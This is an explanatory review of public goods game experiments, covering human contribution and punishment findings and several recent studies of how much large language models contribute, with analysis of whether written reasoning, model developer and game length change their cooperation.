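# Public goods contributions, conditional cooperation and costly punishment by language models

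## What is a public goods game, and how do people play it?

A public goods game is an experiment in which each member of a small group receives money or tokens and decides how much to put into a shared pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all the members, including those who put in nothing. The group earns the most when everyone gives everything, but each member earns more individually by giving less. Economists use the game as a simplified model of paying taxes, maintaining a village water supply or showing restraint in shared fishing grounds, where people who contribute nothing still benefit.

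Isaac, McCue and Plott introduced the standard laboratory version in 1985, and economists have since run it with students, villagers and online volunteers in many countries. More recently, researchers have begun to run it with large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and write replies to the text they receive. Some want to know whether simulated players can stand in for human subjects, and others want to know how groups of AI agents would behave if they had to share resources. Both need the human results to interpret what they find.

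### The payoffs

Call the sum that each player receives at the start of a round the endowment, *e*. Player *i* puts *x* of it into the pot and keeps the rest. With *n* players and a multiplier *m*, the player's earnings for the round are

$$\text{earnings}_i = (e - x_i) + \frac{m}{n}\,(x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n)$$

The fraction *m*/*n* is the marginal per-capita return, which is what a player gets back from each token they put in the pot. Gunnthorsdottir and Thorsteinsson (2021), in *Reciprocity or community?*, explain that the game is a dilemma when the multiplier *m* is between 1 and the number of players *n*. The group then gets back more than one token for each token contributed, but the contributor gets back less than one. If the multiplier were greater than *n*, selfish players would give everything, and if it were less than 1, nobody would have a reason to give.

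*Public goods game* (Giamattei and Llavador, 2020) describes, for economics teachers, a common classroom version in which four anonymous players each receive 20 tokens and the multiplier is 1.6. The marginal per-capita return is therefore 1.6 divided by 4, or 0.4. Whatever the other three do, a player who gives one token gets 0.4 back and so loses 0.6, while the group as a whole gains 0.6. A player who cares only about their own tokens therefore gives nothing in a single round.

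If all four players give their 20 tokens, the multiplier raises the pot from 80 to 128, and each player earns 32. If nobody gives, each keeps 20. If three give everything and one gives nothing, the multiplier raises the pot from 60 to 96, and each player receives 24. The three givers end the round with 24, and the fourth ends with 44, having also kept their own 20. The fourth player is called a free rider, meaning someone who gives nothing or almost nothing and still takes an equal share of the pot.

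| What the four players do | Each giver earns | Each non-giver earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All give 20 | 32 | – | 128 |
| Nobody gives | – | 20 | 80 |
| Three give 20, one gives 0 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| Same, and one giver pays 5 tokens to punish | 19 for the punisher, 24 for the other two | 29 | 96 |

### Adding punishment

The last row of the table is for a longer version of the game, which adds costly punishment. After contributing, players learn what each member gave, and each may then spend some of their own earnings to reduce someone else's. The price varies between experiments. Fehr and Gächter (2002) used a common price of one token for every three removed.

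The free rider in the example gained 12 tokens by holding back, ending with 44 instead of 32. Each punishment token removes 3, so four tokens cancel the gain, and a fifth leaves the free rider with 29, less than they would have had by giving. The effect on the free rider is the same whichever of the three givers spends the five tokens.

Who pays for the punishment makes a large difference to the givers. One who pays all five tokens alone drops from 24 to 19, below the 20 that everyone would have earned if nobody had given anything. The other two keep their 24. If the punishment works and the free rider gives 20 in the next round, all three earn 32 instead of 24, so the punisher recovers the five tokens within a round and the other two gain eight without paying anything. Each giver would therefore like the free rider to be punished at another giver's expense. Giving to the pot but leaving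 others to pay for punishment is called second-order free riding, and it is the standard objection to the idea that punishment by itself solves the problem. In the last round, or in a group whose members will never meet again, the punisher cannot recover the five tokens, so a player who cared only about tokens would not punish at all.

Punishment also lowers the group's total earnings. The five tokens spent and the fifteen removed reduce the total from 116 to 96. If the free rider then starts contributing, the group gains 12 tokens a round, so it takes two rounds to come out ahead. A rise in contributions is therefore a separate finding from a rise in earnings, and some experiments show one without the other.

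### How much people give

Zelmer (2003), in *Linear Public Goods Experiments*, screened 349 studies and pooled the 27 that met her criteria, which covered 711 groups. On average, players gave 37.7 per cent of their endowment, a figure cited in *Aging and wisdom*, a review of how economic decisions change with age. In the four-player example, that would be about 7.5 tokens each, and everyone would earn roughly 24.5, compared with 20 if nobody contributed and 32 if everyone contributed everything.

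Gunnthorsdottir and Thorsteinsson, summarizing experiments with Western university students, report that players on average give about half their endowment in the first round and gradually less after that. They attribute the decline mainly to early givers who become discouraged when they meet free riders. Players differ widely in how much they give, most of all in the early rounds.

In Zelmer's pooled data, people gave more on average when the marginal per-capita return was higher, when they could communicate, when they stayed in the same group and when the instructions put the choice in positive terms. Children gave more than adults. People gave less when endowments were unequal and when they had taken part in such experiments before. They also gave less when the experimenter first asked what they expected of the other players, which is a problem for studies that measure beliefs and behaviour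 in the same session.

A higher return may not increase giving when people decide only once. *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* found that doubling the return from 0.4 to 0.8 in one-shot games changed average giving by less than one percentage point, with a confidence interval of about −6 to +5 points. In a second treatment with the doubled return, giving rose by 4.7 points, which was also not significant. Most laboratory games run for ten rounds or more, so a higher return may increase giving over time, as players react to what their group has earned, but have little effect on the first decision. This is a guess, but it matters for language models because experimenters often give them only one round.

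Giving also does not always fall. In the two-player games of *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, pairs with equal endowments and equal productivity gave about 70 per cent, and their giving stayed roughly level over the rounds. Gunnthorsdottir and Thorsteinsson also collect results from outside the usual student samples. In one-round games in small-scale societies, Henrich and colleagues found average giving from 22 per cent among self-sufficient family farmers to 65 per cent in close-knit groups with a tradition of pooling food. Students in Niger gave less at first than students in France, China and the United States, but their giving did not decline. A model that gave 60 per cent would be giving more than Zelmer's average but less than the two-player pairs, so the fair comparison is with people who played under the same rules.

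*Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu, 2025) reports the largest recent field experiment, which ran ten rounds with 2,591 adults from 134 villages in western Honduras. Players sat in fixed, anonymous groups of five and received 12 lempiras a round. The pot was doubled, so each lempira contributed returned 0.4 to every player, as in the four-player example. Payouts ranged from roughly 98 to 290 lempiras, where a typical rural cash income is about 50 a day. Players did not know in advance how many rounds there would be.

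The villagers gave 6.355 lempiras on average, or 53 per cent of their endowment. Average giving fell from a little above 7 lempiras in the first round to about 6 in the last, a much smaller drop than students usually show. The number who gave nothing rose from 165 to 224 over the same rounds. Players settled early into either high or low giving, and few switched later. Villages where about 60 per cent of players gave more than 5.75 lempiras at the start were very likely to end with high giving, while villages well below that share rarely did. Differences between individual players accounted for 62 per cent of the variation in giving, and differences between villages for only 3 per cent.

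### Conditional cooperators and free riders

A group's average contribution can be 50 per cent because everyone gives half, or because half the players give everything and the rest give nothing. To tell such groups apart, economists sort players by how their giving responds to what others give. A conditional cooperator gives more when others give more. An unconditional contributor gives a fixed, substantial amount whatever others do, and a free rider always gives nothing or close to it.

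Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) devised the method that most later studies copy, called the strategy method. They asked each player to fill in a table showing how much they would give for each average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20. The table affected how much real money players earned, so they had a reason to answer truthfully. About half of the 44 students were conditional cooperators and about a third were free riders. Some of the rest had a hump-shaped response, giving more as others gave more up to a point, and then giving less.

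Papamichalis and colleagues also sorted the Honduran villagers and classed 48.4 per cent as conditional cooperators, 8.5 per cent as free riders and 3.1 per cent as having a hump-shaped response, while 40.0 per cent fitted none of these types. The share of conditional cooperators is close to that of 2001, and the share of free riders is far lower. The two sets of figures do not measure quite the same thing, because the researchers inferred each villager's type from ten rounds of play instead of a completed table. They estimated how a player's giving moved with what the other four had given in the round before. Conditional cooperators gave about a third of a lempira more for each extra lempira from the others, while the players who fitted no type tended to give less when the others had given more. Ten decisions are few for estimating a personal rule, and only about three-quarters of the players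 received the same label for rounds 1 to 5 as for rounds 6 to 10. Some of the gap in free riding may be real, since the villagers had neighbours in the room and the students were anonymous, but part of it could come from the method.

Groups can contribute the same amount on average while following different rules. Gunnthorsdottir and Thorsteinsson compared 156 students in Iceland and the United States, and when players saw only their own group's contributions, average giving was the same in both countries. The Icelanders tended to give unconditionally and the Americans conditionally. When players saw the contributions of everyone in the session, giving rose in Iceland and fell in the United States. A language model whose average matches the human one could also respond differently from people when the information changes.

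### When people can punish

Fehr and Gächter made punishment a central topic of this research with two experiments. In 2000 they compared games with and without a punishment stage. Players gave much more when punishment was possible, whether they stayed in the same group or were regrouped after each round. In 2002 they made sure that no two players met more than once, so a punisher could not gain if the target later gave more. More than four in five players still paid to punish at least once, mostly to punish people who had given less than the average. Fehr and Gächter called this altruistic punishment because the punisher bears the cost and strangers in the target's next group benefit.

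*Justine Effect*, a later experiment with payoffs in Czech crowns, shows the pattern round by round. Without punishment, average giving fell from 10.98 crowns in the first round to 2.98 in the sixth. With punishment, it rose from 11.06 to 12.38, even though players handed out slightly fewer penalty marks by the end (1.61 each, against 1.72 at the start). Ananish Chaudhuri's survey of the literature after 1995 likewise concludes that conditional cooperators can often sustain high contributions by paying to punish. Gürerk and colleagues let people choose between a group with sanctions and one without.

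Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the game with and without punishment in 16 comparable pools of participants around the world. In many places, people paid to punish high givers as well as low givers, a behaviour called antisocial punishment. In some pools, players punished high givers as hard as low givers, and in some, antisocial punishment was strong enough to cancel the effect of punishment on contributions. It was more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law. Researchers still debate why anyone would pay to hurt a generous player. Possible motives include revenge for earlier punishment and resentment of people whose giving makes others look bad.

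Any single experiment on punishment gives one answer for a fixed group size, cost of punishment, game length and many other features. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2026), in *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games*, varied 14 such features at once across 360 conditions, with 7,100 participants who made 147,618 decisions. Depending on the combination, punishment raised the group's welfare by as much as 43 per cent or lowered it by as much as 44 per cent.

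Communication mattered about three times as much as any other feature. The next most important features were the framing (whether players put tokens into the pot or withdraw tokens that are already there), whether players could give part of their endowment or had to give all or nothing, the length of the game, and whether players could see one another's earnings. Longer games made punishment more useful only when players could talk. A statistical model that the researchers trained on the results predicted whether punishment would help or harm in new experiments better than any of 553 human forecasters, including experts.

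The preprint *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) analyzes contributions and efficiency, the two outcomes in the worked example, separately. Its estimate for contributions uses every decision by every player, adjusting for the player and the game, while its estimate for efficiency uses one value per group. Given this study, anyone claiming that punishment works or fails among language models needs to specify the game's settings.

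### How a language model plays

To have a language model play, an experimenter writes a prompt that gives the number of players, how many tokens each has, the multiplier and how the pot is shared out. The model writes a reply, usually in a fixed format set by the prompt, and a short program extracts the contribution from it. The model doesn't remember earlier prompts, so in a repeated game each new prompt includes a record of the earlier rounds. In a game with punishment, the experimenter sends another prompt that lists what everyone gave and asks for a second decision. Replies are partly random, so the same prompt can yield 10 tokens once and 20 the next time, and experimenters run each game many times and report the average and the spread. The other players may be copies of the same model (self-play), different models, or scripted players that follow a rule the experimenter fixed in advance.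 Small changes to the rules matter as much with models as with people. *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) used the common multiplier of 1.6, but in its repeated game each player's earnings became the endowment for the next round, whereas Giamattei and Llavador's students start every round with 20 new tokens. When earnings carry over, a group can give more tokens each round but a smaller share of what it has. The stakes also differ, because a model's tokens are usually only numbers in a text, while a Honduran villager went home with several days' income.

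## How much do models contribute in a single round, and does reasoning lower it?

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, gave each of ten language models the same single-round contribution decision 100 times. Some models contributed nearly every time and others never did. The ten formed five pairs, each with one model that answers more or less directly and one reasoning model, which is trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. Li and Shirado used these pairs to test whether the extra writing makes a model more or less willing to give.

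Each model played one member of a group of four, and every member started with 100 points. A player could keep the points or contribute all 100 to a group project, which doubled them and split them evenly among the four members. The marginal per-capita return was 0.5, slightly higher than the 0.4 of the classroom game. At that return, contributing left a player 50 points worse off than keeping the points, whatever the others did. If all four contributed, each ended with 200 points, compared with 100 if nobody did.

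Li and Shirado set no goal in the prompt. They described the rules and added that everything else, including preferable strategies, trust and future interaction, was uncertain. They left the future open on purpose, because people tend to stop giving when they know a round is the last. The game had only one round, but the models were not told this, so some of their contributions may have been aimed at gains in later rounds.

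They also ran two simpler games. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to keep 100 points or give them to the partner, who receives double. In the dictator game, one player divides 100 points with a partner who has no points and no say in the split.

| Model | Long chain of thought first? | Public goods: gave, out of 100 | Prisoner's dilemma: gave, out of 100 | Dictator game: average share given |
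|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | no | 96 | 95 | 50% |
| o1 | yes | 20 | 16 | 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | no | 100 | 96 | 47% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | yes | 2 | 3 | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | no | 23 | 3 | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 0 | 0 | 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | no | 99 | 100 | 41% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | yes | 93 | 96 | 32% |
| Qwen3-30B | no | 64 | 100 | 50% |
| Qwen3-30B, extended thinking | yes | 0 | 0 | 10% |

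The reasoning model gave less in all five pairs and in all three games. In the public goods game, the gap was 98 runs out of 100 for Google's models, 76 for OpenAI's, 64 for Qwen3-30B, 23 for DeepSeek's and 6 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A figure based on 100 runs can vary by up to about ten points by chance, and the Claude gap is barely significant at the usual statistical threshold.

GPT-4o and o1 may differ in more than the chain of thought, since OpenAI released the first in May 2024 and the second in December. Li and Shirado assume that models released close together by one developer share most of their training data and architecture. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-30B give a cleaner comparison, because each model ran with extended thinking off and then on. Turning it on removed 6 contributions out of 100 for Claude and all 64 for Qwen.

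DeepSeek-V3's behavior doesn't fit well with the idea that reasoning causes low giving. It is not a reasoning model, yet it contributed in only 23 runs of the public goods game and cooperated in only 3 of the prisoner's dilemma, while giving away almost half its points in the dictator game. Li and Shirado note that models of this kind sometimes produce answers that look reasoned, so V3 may have briefly compared the payoffs before choosing. It might have shared in the dictator game because there is no other player's choice to consider. Whether or not these explanations are right, a model can free-ride without a long chain of thought.

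Few of these figures are close to the human averages of roughly 40 to 50 per cent. Individual people's contributions also vary widely around those averages, whereas GPT-4o gave the same answer in 96 runs out of 100. The all-or-nothing rule makes the comparison even rougher, since someone who would have given 8 tokens out of 20 has to give all or nothing.

Li and Shirado always listed giving first, as Option A, and they acknowledge that models can favour an option because of its position. This may partly explain some of the near-perfect scores, but it can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o picked Option A in only 13 of 100 runs of a game where Option A meant punishing a partner. In preliminary runs, they also found that o1 gave somewhat more often when the endowment was larger, so its 20 per cent rate of giving in the 100-point game could change with a different endowment.

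### Making GPT-4o write out its steps

Comparisons between different models can't establish that the chain of thought causes the drop, so Li and Shirado varied how much a single model, GPT-4o, wrote before answering. They asked it for a list with a fixed number of reasoning steps and a conclusion naming its chosen option, and repeated the request until the list had the right length.

Without extra reasoning steps, GPT-4o gave in 96 per cent of runs. Giving fell by about 60 per cent with five or six steps and stayed low as more were added, reaching 33 per cent with 15. This suggests that whether the model compares the payoffs at all matters more than how long it reasons.

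Reflection, a different technique, had a similar effect. Li and Shirado added GPT-4o's first answer to the conversation, then had it review that answer and choose again. Giving fell by 57.7 per cent, from about 96 in 100 to about 41.

The difficulty is that GPT-4o's steps can include self-interest, which the prompt did not ask for. Li and Shirado fixed the number of steps but left their content to the model. In one five-step run, GPT-4o clarified the objective, considered the consequences of giving and of keeping, compared them, and finished by accounting for uncertainty and, in the published wording, "maximizing self-interest" ("ensure self-interest" in the earlier preprint).

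Once GPT-4o has written that phrase, it follows that a player should keep the points, because keeping always earns a player 50 points more. If it had instead written that the objective was the group's total, the arithmetic would have favoured giving, because each contribution adds 100 points to the total. Both calculations are easy, so the choice of objective determines the result.

The test therefore shows that GPT-4o gives less after writing its own reasoning steps. Li and Shirado do not report a version in which the steps had to consider the group's earnings, which would separate the effect of writing more from the effect of writing about self-interest. So chain of thought may lower giving mainly because GPT-4o tends to treat any question involving points as a problem of maximizing them.

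Li and Shirado took their title from a 2012 experiment by David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak, who found that people gave more when they had to decide quickly than when they took time to reflect. They see the same pattern in the models, comparing direct answers to intuition and chains of thought to reflection. They acknowledge that later experiments on people have produced mixed results.

People under time pressure and models that print only the option they choose may both give more often, but for unrelated reasons. In the preprint, o1 took 25.89 seconds to respond on average and GPT-4o took 1.85, but GPT-4o was faster because its replies were short, which doesn't show that it acted on impulse.

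Li and Shirado also found that groups earned less the more o1 players they contained. They worry that someone who asks a reasoning model whether to contribute to a shared cost may mistake advice to free-ride for the intelligent answer. That worry depends on reasoning being the main reason models withhold contributions, and the next two studies give grounds to doubt that it is.

### Twenty-five models from seven developers

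In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, in 51,906 trials. A trial is usually a whole game of ten rounds, and each prompt stated the total number of rounds. Affonso labeled the options with neutral letters such as J and F and shuffled both the letters and their order, so a preference for "Option A" can't explain the models' choices.

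He ran the models in two groups. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played against one another, copies of themselves, and scripted players, with five trials for each combination. Nine more expensive models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, played against only scripted players, with one trial for each combination.

Affonso reports how often each model cooperated across ten games: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games, a shared resource that collapses if players take too much, a restaurant bill that diners split equally, and a bar that is worth visiting only when it isn't crowded. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The models were much closer together in games of coordination and competition, so a lack of strategic ability is unlikely to explain the spread.

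The study includes three models that Affonso labels as thinking, each with a counterpart that lacks the label. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8 per cent of the time without thinking and 39.3 per cent with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time without thinking and 26.5 per cent with it. DeepSeek-R1 cooperated more than DeepSeek-V3, at 36.6 per cent against 31.0, which reverses the order that Li and Shirado found. All three gaps are much smaller than the 64 and 98 points in Li and Shirado's table.

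Affonso concludes that the developer explains more of the variation in cooperation than size, reasoning or generation. The change from one generation to the next looks like this within each product line:

| Developer and product line | Cooperation rate, older model to newer (per cent) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Mini | GPT-4o Mini 50.3, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5, GPT-5 Mini 6.3 |
| OpenAI, Nano | GPT-4.1 Nano 15.1, GPT-5 Nano 1.5 |
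| OpenAI, full size | GPT-4.1 53.7, GPT-5.3 23.0, GPT-5.4 48.4 |
| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash 8.3, Gemini 2.5 Flash 28.5, Gemini 3 Flash 56.8 |
| Google, Pro | Gemini 3 Pro 56.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro 35.7 |
| Anthropic, Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 69.0, Claude Sonnet 4.6 70.9 |
| Anthropic, Opus | Claude Opus 4.5 70.4, Claude Opus 4.6 71.5 |

Affonso describes a steady fall in cooperation at OpenAI, from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent, and a rise at Google, from 8.3 to 56.8. These trends fit the small, cheap models but fit the larger ones badly. GPT-5.4 cooperated about as often as GPT-4o Mini had, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated less than Gemini 3 Pro. The OpenAI figures also compare models of different sizes, starting with a Mini and ending with a Nano. Even between Mini models, though, cooperation fell from half the time with GPT-4o Mini to about one time in sixteen with GPT-5 Mini.

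The evidence for the claim about developers is weaker than its wording suggests. Affonso gives averages and ranges for each developer but no analysis of variance. In a rough analysis using the published rates, developer accounts for about 40 per cent of the variance among the 25 models. Sorting the models at random into seven groups of the same sizes would account for 25 per cent on average, partly because three developers have only one model in the study, and a single model always matches its group's average. The developer probably matters, mostly because Anthropic's four larger models all have rates near 70 per cent, but 25 models are too few to say how much.

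By the same calculation, sorting the models into thinking and non-thinking accounts for about 1 per cent of the variance. This is weak evidence against an effect of reasoning, because it depends on how the models are labelled. Affonso lists GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano as non-thinking models, although GPT-5.2, from the same series, has an adjustable reasoning setting. If the two smaller models also reasoned before they answered, two of the lowest rates in the study belong to reasoning models. Relabelling only those two raises the share to about 19 per cent. Other recent models in the list may also be mislabelled, and some of them cooperated often, so correcting every label could raise or lower the share.

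How often a model cooperates also depends partly on how its partners behave. In the rounds that Affonso used to measure each model's responses, Claude Opus 4.6's partners cooperated 72 per cent of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5's partners 50 per cent. Opus played only scripted players, while Haiku also played models such as GPT-5 Nano that almost never cooperate. Differences between their partners may therefore explain some of the 30-point gap in cooperation between Anthropic's cheap and expensive models. The models may also have influenced their partners, since a scripted player that copies its partner's last move will cooperate more with a partner who cooperates.

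Affonso attributes the differences between developers to the later stages of training, when a company rewards some kinds of reply over others, but he accepts that his data can't confirm the cause. Open models, which anyone can download, also differ by family. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) compared Llama, Mistral and Qwen with people in earlier game experiments. Llama came close to human patterns of cooperation, while Qwen came close to the Nash equilibrium, in which no player could earn more by changing only their own choice. In a single-round public goods game, the Nash equilibrium is for nobody to give.

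### What Affonso's rates say about public goods games

Affonso reports one pooled rate for each model, with no separate rate for the public goods games. The pooled trials are weighted heavily towards the prisoner's dilemma. He lists 13 scripted strategies for that game and three general ones for any game. If the expensive models played against all 13 in each of the four versions, the prisoner's dilemma accounted for about three-quarters of their trials. That assumption roughly fits the number of trials he reports for them. One chart in the paper labels the pooled rates as prisoner's dilemma rates.

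Affonso also seems to misdescribe the payoffs in his public goods games. Each of four players gives between 0 and 10 tokens, and he states that the total is "multiplied by MPCR and shared equally", with a marginal per-capita return (MPCR) of 0.8, 0.5 or 0.3. Taken literally, an MPCR of 0.8 would turn ten tokens into eight, to be divided among the four players. Giving would then make the whole group poorer, and there would be no dilemma. Most likely the wording is careless and each player received 0.8 tokens for every token in the pot, but anyone using his public raw data should check how the games ran. It is also unclear how he turned a choice between 0 and 10 tokens into a rate of cooperation.

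His first-round results are more useful than the pooled rates for a question about single rounds, because the models had no history to respond to, although they knew that nine more rounds would follow. Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in every first round. The first-round cooperation rate was 89.7 per cent for GPT-4.1, 86.9 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, 62.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 12.8 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.4 per cent for GPT-5 Nano.

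In Li and Shirado's experiments, Gemini 2.0 Flash contributed in all 100 runs and cooperated in 96 of the prisoner's dilemmas. Its first-round rate in Affonso's experiment was more than 80 points lower, before any partner had acted. The wording of the rules, the payoffs, the labels, the order of the options and the length of the game all differed between the two experiments, so it is impossible to tell which change mattered most. This difference, in one model with no change in its reasoning, is as large as most of the gaps that Li and Shirado attribute to reasoning.

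### One round, with instructions to maximize points

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested single rounds directly in *CoopEval*, as a baseline for their main study of rules that help selfish players cooperate, such as contracts and reputations. Their four social dilemmas included a public goods game with three players and a multiplier of 1.5, which gives a marginal per-capita return of 0.5, the same as in Li and Shirado's game.

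The study had six entrants: Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 with low reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash with medium reasoning and again with none, GPT-4o, and a version of Qwen3-30B. The researchers told every model to maximize its own total points and replaced the names of the options with neutral labels. A model could also answer with probabilities, such as 80 per cent for one option and 20 per cent for the other, and a program then drew the choice. Every line-up of models played three times, which is too few to say much about any one match, but the results are more informative across hundreds of matches.

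All the newer models chose the selfish option almost every time in all four games. On a scale where 0 is what players earn if everyone is selfish and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates, the six averaged 0.07. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in the other games but free-rode in about 80 per cent of its public goods decisions. Some of its remaining cooperation may not have been generosity, because in some replies it recognized which option paid more and still mixed its choices to "stay unpredictable".

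Tewolde and colleagues stress that models without reasoning were as selfish as the others, and they contrast this with Li and Shirado's result. They count two models as non-reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash in its plain mode and Qwen3-30B, but they asked every model except plain Gemini to write out a chain of thought before choosing. Their evidence on answers given without written reasoning therefore comes from only one model. They speculate, but do not test, that developers now train all models partly on text produced by reasoning models, so that even a direct answer may resemble a reasoned one.

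The instruction to maximize points probably matters more. Under that instruction, keeping the endowment is the only correct answer in a single round, so the result partly measures whether a model follows instructions. Tewolde and colleagues chose the instruction because a game is only a dilemma if players care about their own payoffs, and they wanted to find out what would make selfish players cooperate.

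Several models appear in more than one of these studies, which helps to show how much depends on the setting.

| Model | Li and Shirado: one round, no goal | Affonso: ten rounds, ten games pooled | Tewolde and colleagues: one round, maximize own points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | – | about 20% |
| Qwen3-30B (different versions) | 64% | – | close to 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 8.3% | – |
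| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | 31.0% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 36.6% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 69.0% | close to 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | – | 56.8% | close to 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash cooperated in more than half of Affonso's rounds and almost never in the single rounds of *CoopEval*. These findings are compatible because in a game of ten rounds, a player can lose later by being selfish now, so cooperation can benefit even a selfish player if partners respond to it. In a single round with a stated goal, it can't. The studies also differ in their games and wording, but Tewolde and colleagues isolated the effect of length. When the same models, under the same instruction, played repeatedly without knowing which round would be the last, their average on the 0-to-1 scale rose from 0.07 to 0.59. Cooperation was harder to achieve in public goods games than in the others, and GPT-5.2,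 GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often kept their points in the first round even when the game was repeated.

GPT-4o gave in 96 per cent of single rounds with no goal and no extra steps, in 33 per cent with 15 written steps and no goal, and in about 20 per cent with a chain of thought and an instruction to maximize its points. The written steps seem to account for most of the fall, but this comparison is rough because the group size and the wording also changed between the second figure and the third. Newer models may differ. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave in 93 per cent of runs while reasoning at length about a prompt that set no goal, which suggests that a long chain of thought can still end in giving when the model has not been told to be selfish.

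Careful reasoning could also favour giving in a single round. If the other players are likely to choose as you do, the realistic outcomes of Li and Shirado's game are that everyone gives and earns 200 points or that nobody gives and earns 100. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel collected over 200,000 decisions from seven frontier models and found that cooperation depended on whether the other player's choices tended to match the model's own. When they did, models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy of themselves. Li and Shirado described the other three players only as participants, so neither GPT-4o nor o1 was given a reason to expect matching choices.

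The newest models in these experiments are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Affonso tested only against scripted players in a study from April 2026. The newest models with a single-round result under a prompt that sets no goal are those Li and Shirado tested, which date from 2024 and the first half of 2025.

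## Do models match what others contribute?

GPT-4o gave its points in 96 of Li and Shirado's 100 single-round games without knowing what the other three players would do. An unconditional contributor would do this, and so would a conditional cooperator who expected the others to give. The two would behave differently only if the others held back, so an experimenter has to vary the others' contributions and see how the model's contribution changes to find out which description fits.

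### Turning answers into a slope

The strategy method does this through the table that each player fills in. Researchers often summarize such a table by fitting a straight line to the answers:

$$\text{own contribution} = a + b \times \text{others' average}$$

The intercept *a* is what the player gives when the others give nothing. The slope *b* is how many more tokens the player gives for each extra token in the others' average. A standard regression finds the *a* and *b* that minimize the sum of the squared distances between the line and the player's answers. For example, a player who answers 2 when the others give 0, 8 when they average 10 and 14 when they average 20 has an intercept of 2 and a slope of 0.6.

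A slope of 1 with an intercept of 0 means exact matching. A player with a slope near 0 can be a free rider, if the intercept is also near 0, or an unconditional contributor, if the intercept is 12, for example. The slope can also be 0 when a player's giving depends heavily on what the others give, as with someone who gives nothing when the others give nothing, 10 when they average 10, and nothing again when they average 20.

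### Why partial matching makes giving fall

Suppose all four players in a group follow the rule in the example, giving 2 tokens plus 0.6 times what the others averaged in the round before. If everyone opens at 12, everyone gives 2 + 0.6 × 12 = 9.2 in the second round, then 7.5, then 6.5. Giving stops changing when the rule returns the same number that went into it:

$$x = 2 + 0.6x, \quad\text{so}\quad x = \frac{2}{1-0.6} = 5$$

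In general, the resting point is *a*/(1 − *b*), provided the slope *b* is below 1. Each round multiplies the distance to it by *b*, so here the distance goes from 7 tokens to 4.2, 2.5 and 1.5, and by the tenth round the group gives about 5.1. Giving falls because each player only partly matches the others, even though nobody in this group is a free rider or changes their rule.

A single free rider makes contributions fall faster. The other three players now respond to an average that includes a zero, so their rule becomes 2 + 0.4*x* and their contributions settle at 3.3 tokens. The whole group then averages 2.5 tokens, half of what it would without the free rider. Exact matchers would keep giving 12 among themselves, but with a free rider in the group they give 12, then 8, 5.3 and 3.6, and continue towards zero. This fits Gunnthorsdottir and Thorsteinsson's explanation that early givers become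 discouraged when they meet free riders.

The same rule can also make giving rise. A group that starts at 2 tokens gives 3.2, then 3.9, then 4.4, approaching the same 5. Students usually start at about half their endowment, which is above the level their rules lead to, so their giving falls. A group whose giving stays level or rises may still be matching closely.

### Qwen 2.5 at three sizes

In the working draft *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, independent researcher Teo (2026) applied the strategy method to Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. He used a single family so that the models would differ mainly in size, measured in billions of parameters (B), the numbers adjusted during training.

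His main experiment copied the rules of Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter: fixed groups of four, ten rounds, 20 tokens a round and a return of 0.4. He ran every combination of six model sizes from 0.5B to 32B, five temperatures (temperature controls how random the replies are), two levels of numerical precision, three prompt wordings and two versions of each model. One version only continues text, and the other was trained further to follow instructions. Each of the 360 combinations had 24 groups, to match the 96 people in Herrmann and colleagues' St. Gallen sample.

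Teo used three of the sizes for the strategy method. In the prompt, he explained the rules and told the model to suppose that the other three participants each put a certain number of tokens in the pot. He used eleven amounts (0, 2, 4 and so on up to 20) and asked twenty times for each, so each slope is based on 220 answers.

| Model | Slope, across five temperatures | Standard error of the slope |
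|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 0.12 to 0.23 | 0.04 to 0.07 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0.25 to 0.34 | 0.16 to 0.18 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 0.47 to 0.70 | 0.07 to 0.15 |

The slope rises with model size at every temperature, but the evidence from the 7B model, in the middle row, is weak. Each of its five slopes is less than two standard errors from zero. A standard error measures how much an estimate would vary if the experimenter repeated the test. Averaged over the temperatures, the 32B slope is about 0.27 above the 7B slope, which is roughly three standard errors if the five sets of answers are independent. The 7B slope is only about 0.11 above the 1.5B slope, and that difference could be chance.

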